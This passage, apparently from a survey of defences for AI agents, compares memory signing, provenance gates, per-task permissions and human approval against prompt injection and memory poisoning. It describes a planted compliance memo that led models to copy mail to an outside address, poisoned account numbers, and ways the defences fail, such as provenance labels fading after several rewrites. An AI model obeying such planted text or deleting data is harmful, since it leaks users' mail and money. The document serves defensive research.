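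CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in the task-tampering benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. That is probably close to a worst case, because every task in the benchmark depends on information in outside text, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that designs like this struggle most when outside text determines which steps are needed. For example, the planner can't plan in advance if an accountant asks the assistant to follow a supplier's instructions for registering on a new portal. CaMeL should interfere much less with a fixed monthly payment routine.

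The design protects against a poisoned memory only if the memory keeps its tag. If the assistant saves a false account number from an email, and the software later treats the assistant's own notes as trusted, the policy will approve a payment to that account.

### Filters for poisoned memories

Defences against prompt injection don't necessarily work against memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues found that detectors miss poison that has no visible sign of an attack, such as a plausible false fact. They also point out that agents typically save whatever the model selects without checking it first.

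Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested six defences in the same setting. A document in the agent's files, disguised as a compliance memo, contains an instruction to copy all outgoing mail to an outside address. In the first session, the user asks the agent to save any compliance rules it finds. Three sessions later, the user asks for a project email. Leong used nine open models that had stored the instruction in every run, so the test covers only what happens after the instruction is stored.

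Two of the defences failed because they filtered only the user's request, and the attack was in the document. Two others, a small classifier and a small language model, examined the document but didn't flag it. In a separate test, three leading models did flag it, so a stronger judge might have worked. With explicit security rules added to the system prompt, the attack still succeeded 77.8% of the time on average. The memo presented the forwarding as a compliance duty, which most of the models prioritised over the rules.

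The sixth defence removed the tool for reading stored facts, so the agent could list their names but not see their contents. This reduced attack success to zero for eight of the nine models, and the ninth gave results that Leong could not reproduce. In another test, however, three models found the original memo in the document files and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Removing a poisoned memory therefore doesn't help much if the agent can read the same text again later.

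It also deprives the agent of all the benefit of its stored facts. Torres and colleagues propose a milder defence that sets rules for what an agent may save and checks each memory when the agent retrieves it. They report far fewer successful attacks, but only against attackers who did not adapt to the rules.

### Signed memories and majority votes

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) argues that a filter which checks only content can never guarantee protection, because a patient attacker can always write a fluent, relevant and false memory entry that passes it. The argument leaves open how many attacks a good filter would stop in practice. Sharma instead proposes recording where each memory came from when the agent saves it.

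The software signs each memory with a secret key and ignores any memory without a valid signature. Sharma tested this on an assistant that answers questions about company rules, such as spending limits. When the attacker bypassed the agent and wrote directly to the memory, signatures reduced the attack success rate from 93–100% to zero.

Signatures don't help when the agent saves the poisoned entry itself. If the office assistant reads a false account number in an email and saves it, the note gets a valid signature because the assistant wrote it. When poisoned entries were saved through the normal route, attack success stayed above 90%.

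For this case, Sharma adds a vote. The software retrieves m relevant memories, draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those alone. It does this several times, and another model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The most common verdict decides which answer the user sees. If t of the m memories are poisoned, the probability that a draw includes at least one of them is:

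p = 1 − C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With one poisoned memory among 20 and five memories per draw, the chance p that a draw includes the poisoned memory is 25%. The attacker needs it to appear in at least three of the five draws, which happens about 10.4% of the time. The true success rate should be no higher than this, because the model won't always repeat the false claim when the poisoned memory is drawn. Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials (95% interval 5.8% to 10.9%).

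In a more realistic test, the attacker got the agent to save the malicious content by asking it ordinary questions. The defence reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3% of 150 trials.

The protection depends on the attacker planting very few memories. With three planted among 20, the limit rises from 10.4% to 68.4%. When a memory held ten genuine entries and three poisoned ones, 92.7% of attacks succeeded. An attacker who can email the assistant every week could plant that many unless something restricts repeated entries, so Sharma recommends quotas and a check for near-duplicates.

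Correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, and each question needed ten model calls instead of one. The loss could be larger where only one memory holds the answer. A supplier's real account number, stored once among 20 memories, has the same 25% chance of appearing in a draw as a false one, so the vote would often discard both. Sharma had also written down the correct answer and the attacker's answer for every scenario. A firm won't have such a list, which makes the judge's job harder.

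### Tracing a memory to its source

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also signs memories, but adds a record of what each memory was based on. When the assistant turns an email into a supplier note, the software links the note to the email. Because the email came from outside, the software labels the note as untrusted, along with any later summary that relies on the note.

The assistant can still use an untrusted memory to answer questions. A gate outside the model blocks only sensitive actions that depend on that memory, such as payments. For example, the accountant can ask what the supplier's last email said, but the assistant can't send money to the account listed in it.

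Ouyang and Hou compared the full system against signatures alone in three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which the poison came from an unknown writer. The full system stopped all three, including one in which the agent rewrote hostile material in its own words before saving it. Because the script fixed the attacks and the agent's behaviour, the result shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work. In a test with real models, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 runs without the defence and in none with it. The true rate with the defence could be as high as 16%.

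The quarantine preserved much more of the useful memory than a defence that blocked recall. It allowed all four scripted everyday tasks, while blocking recall allowed none. Ouyang and Hou also wrote 13 cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, such as a genuine bill next to a note from a stranger. A defence that refused every sensitive action when untrusted text was present completed none of them. A defence that checked the source of each value separately completed nine and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

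The weak point is the link between memories. A model estimates how strongly each memory influenced the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the untrusted label passes on only if the link is stronger than a threshold. Suppose the first link has strength 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker. The strength of link number k is then:

0.9 × 0.7^(k − 1)

With a threshold of 0.3, the label remains after four rewrites, because the fourth link has a strength of about 0.31. The fifth has a strength of 0.22, so the label disappears and the gate allows the action. A lower threshold would fix this case but could label more harmless memories as untrusted.

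The label is also lost if the agent saves a memory without recording its source. A stricter setting prevents such memories from triggering sensitive actions, but this also blocks sensitive actions based on a reminder the user gave directly if its source wasn't recorded, unless the user confirms it again.

### Confirmation and expiry

A simpler defence is to ask the user before saving anything. Attacks on real products suggest that the details of the question matter. Rehberger's attack on Gemini used the user's "yes" to a different question as permission to save. A useful confirmation would show the exact text and where it came from, for example "New bank account for this supplier, from an email received today". The accountant would then have a reason to check the register. But if the assistant asks about every trivial note, she will probably stop reading the questions.

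Expiry would limit how long a false memory can do harm, though the evidence for it is indirect. In MemoryDojo, poison faded on its own in every memory system except Letta, so a time limit would probably help Letta most. Expiry does little against an attack that renews itself, like the one in *Zombie Agents* that made the agent revisit the attacker's page. It also deletes genuine memories. Sharma's system has a crude form of expiry, because changing the secret key every 30 to 90 days, as he recommends, makes all earlier memories unusable. A firm might instead let sensitive details such as account numbers expire quickly and keep harmless preferences for years.

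### Permissions for each task

None of the defences described so far removes an unneeded power from the agent. The most direct remedy is to delete tools that the job doesn't require. Where the requirements vary, software can set permissions for each task.

*Progent* (2025) uses a language model to read the user's request and set permissions for each tool. The office assistant would get the payment tool on Friday, when the accountant asks it to pay, but not on Monday, when she asks only for a list. Neither a confusing reminder nor an attacker could make it pay on Monday.

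*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes three weaknesses in this approach. The rules cover only tool calls, so an attacker can still corrupt what the agent tells the user. People make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Progent can also update its permissions during a task based on the results of earlier tool calls, so text planted in those results may loosen the restrictions meant to contain the attack.

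Progent barely reduced task tampering in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, and agents using it completed about a fifth fewer ordinary tasks. It should do far better at preventing an assistant that only needs to list invoices from stealing contracts, because the theft requires a tool that the task does not.

To stop false values, the firm can put the check in the system that carries out the action. For example, the payment software can accept only accounts in the supplier register. The software then rejects a planted account number whether the assistant read it this morning or saved it a month ago. The check also catches account numbers the assistant misreads, but someone has to keep the register accurate.

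### Human approval

Requiring approval for important actions directly addresses excessive autonomy. It might have prevented the Replit deletion and the loss of Yue's emails if the software had enforced it.

The protection that approval gives depends on whether people examine what they approve. The best available figure is a 93% approval rate, which one vendor reported for its coding agent. Careful people would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 95 of every 100 requests deserved approval, careful users could have produced that rate, but if only 90 did, users must have approved at least three bad ones. The vendor could check by including a few test requests that users ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

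There is better evidence that attackers can exploit approval requests, as Microsoft's red team did by wearing people down with repeated ones. Fewer requests might therefore give more protection. An accountant who approves five payments a week can compare each one with an invoice, but she can't check every search the assistant runs and every file it opens as carefully.

The user also needs to see the details of the action. In Leong's experiment, GPT-5.4 never leaked the project document in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft, largely because it almost never sent anything. When the user supplied the text and asked for it to be sent, GPT-5.4 also sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. The user had approved an email, but not the extra recipient. The approval screen should therefore take the recipients, amounts and account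 numbers from the pending action itself, because a hijacked model could leave them out of its own description.

### Restriction and self-correction

Maccherone objected that restricting agents makes them less able to fix their own problems. An agent with a fixed plan, for example, can't respond when the invoice turns out to be in a second attachment. The figures for CaMeL and Progent lend this objection some support.

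But a restricted agent can still correct itself if the software gives it specific feedback. When Nikolaou and colleagues' checker rejects a plan, it sends the planner an example of a run that would break a rule. The planner can then revise the plan, for instance by adding a missing approval, before anything has gone wrong.

Ouyang and Hou tested several responses to a blocked action on six banking tasks from AgentDojo. Every response stopped all the attacks. When the gate simply refused, the agent completed four of the six tasks. Removing the hostile text and letting the agent try again also led to four completed tasks, but the agent kept repeating the forbidden call and was refused more than five times per task on average. When the gate replaced the attacker's account number or amount with the correct value from a trusted bill, the agent completed five tasks and was refused an average of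 once every three tasks.

Six tasks are too few to show that five is better than four, although the drop in refusals is large. The researchers also took the trusted bill from the benchmark's answers. A real firm could not repair the call without a reliable source for the correct value, such as a supplier register.

Permission to repair can also be narrow. The firm could let the assistant cancel a payment it made within the past hour, without letting it cancel anyone else's or make a new one. This keeps most of the benefit that Maccherone wants to protect. However, it prevents the agent from inventing a repair that nobody expected, and a firm has to decide whether that ability is worth the harm it could cause.

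### Defences and risks compared

In this table, "prevents" means the defence removes the problem in the cases described, and "reduces harm" means it makes failures rarer or less damaging.

| Defence | Goal hijacking | Memory poisoning | Excessive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model, or steering its internal activity | Reduces harm, less so against adaptive attacks and false values | Reduces harm when the poison is an instruction | No effect |
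| Detectors | Reduces harm, mainly from crude attacks | Reduces harm, but misses plausible false facts | No effect |
| Fixed plan with tagged values (CaMeL) | Prevents new steps; reduces harm from false values | Reduces harm if memories keep their tags | Reduces harm if the policies refuse unneeded actions |
| Removing recall | No effect | Prevents use of the stored copy, but not of the original document | No effect |
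| Signed memories | No effect | Prevents use of entries written without the key; no effect on poison the agent saves | No effect |
| Random draws and a vote | No effect | Reduces harm from a few poisoned entries | No effect |
| Source labels with a gate on sensitive actions | Reduces harm if the gate also covers new tool results | Reduces harm while the labels survive | No effect on unneeded powers |
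| Confirmation and expiry of memories | No effect | Reduces harm, with little direct evidence | No effect |
| Narrow tools and per-task permissions | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Prevents unneeded functions and permissions |
| Checks in the system that carries out the action | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Prevents actions that break the rules |
| Human approval | Reduces harm if people check the details | Reduces harm if people check the details | Prevents unreviewed actions, but not careless approval |
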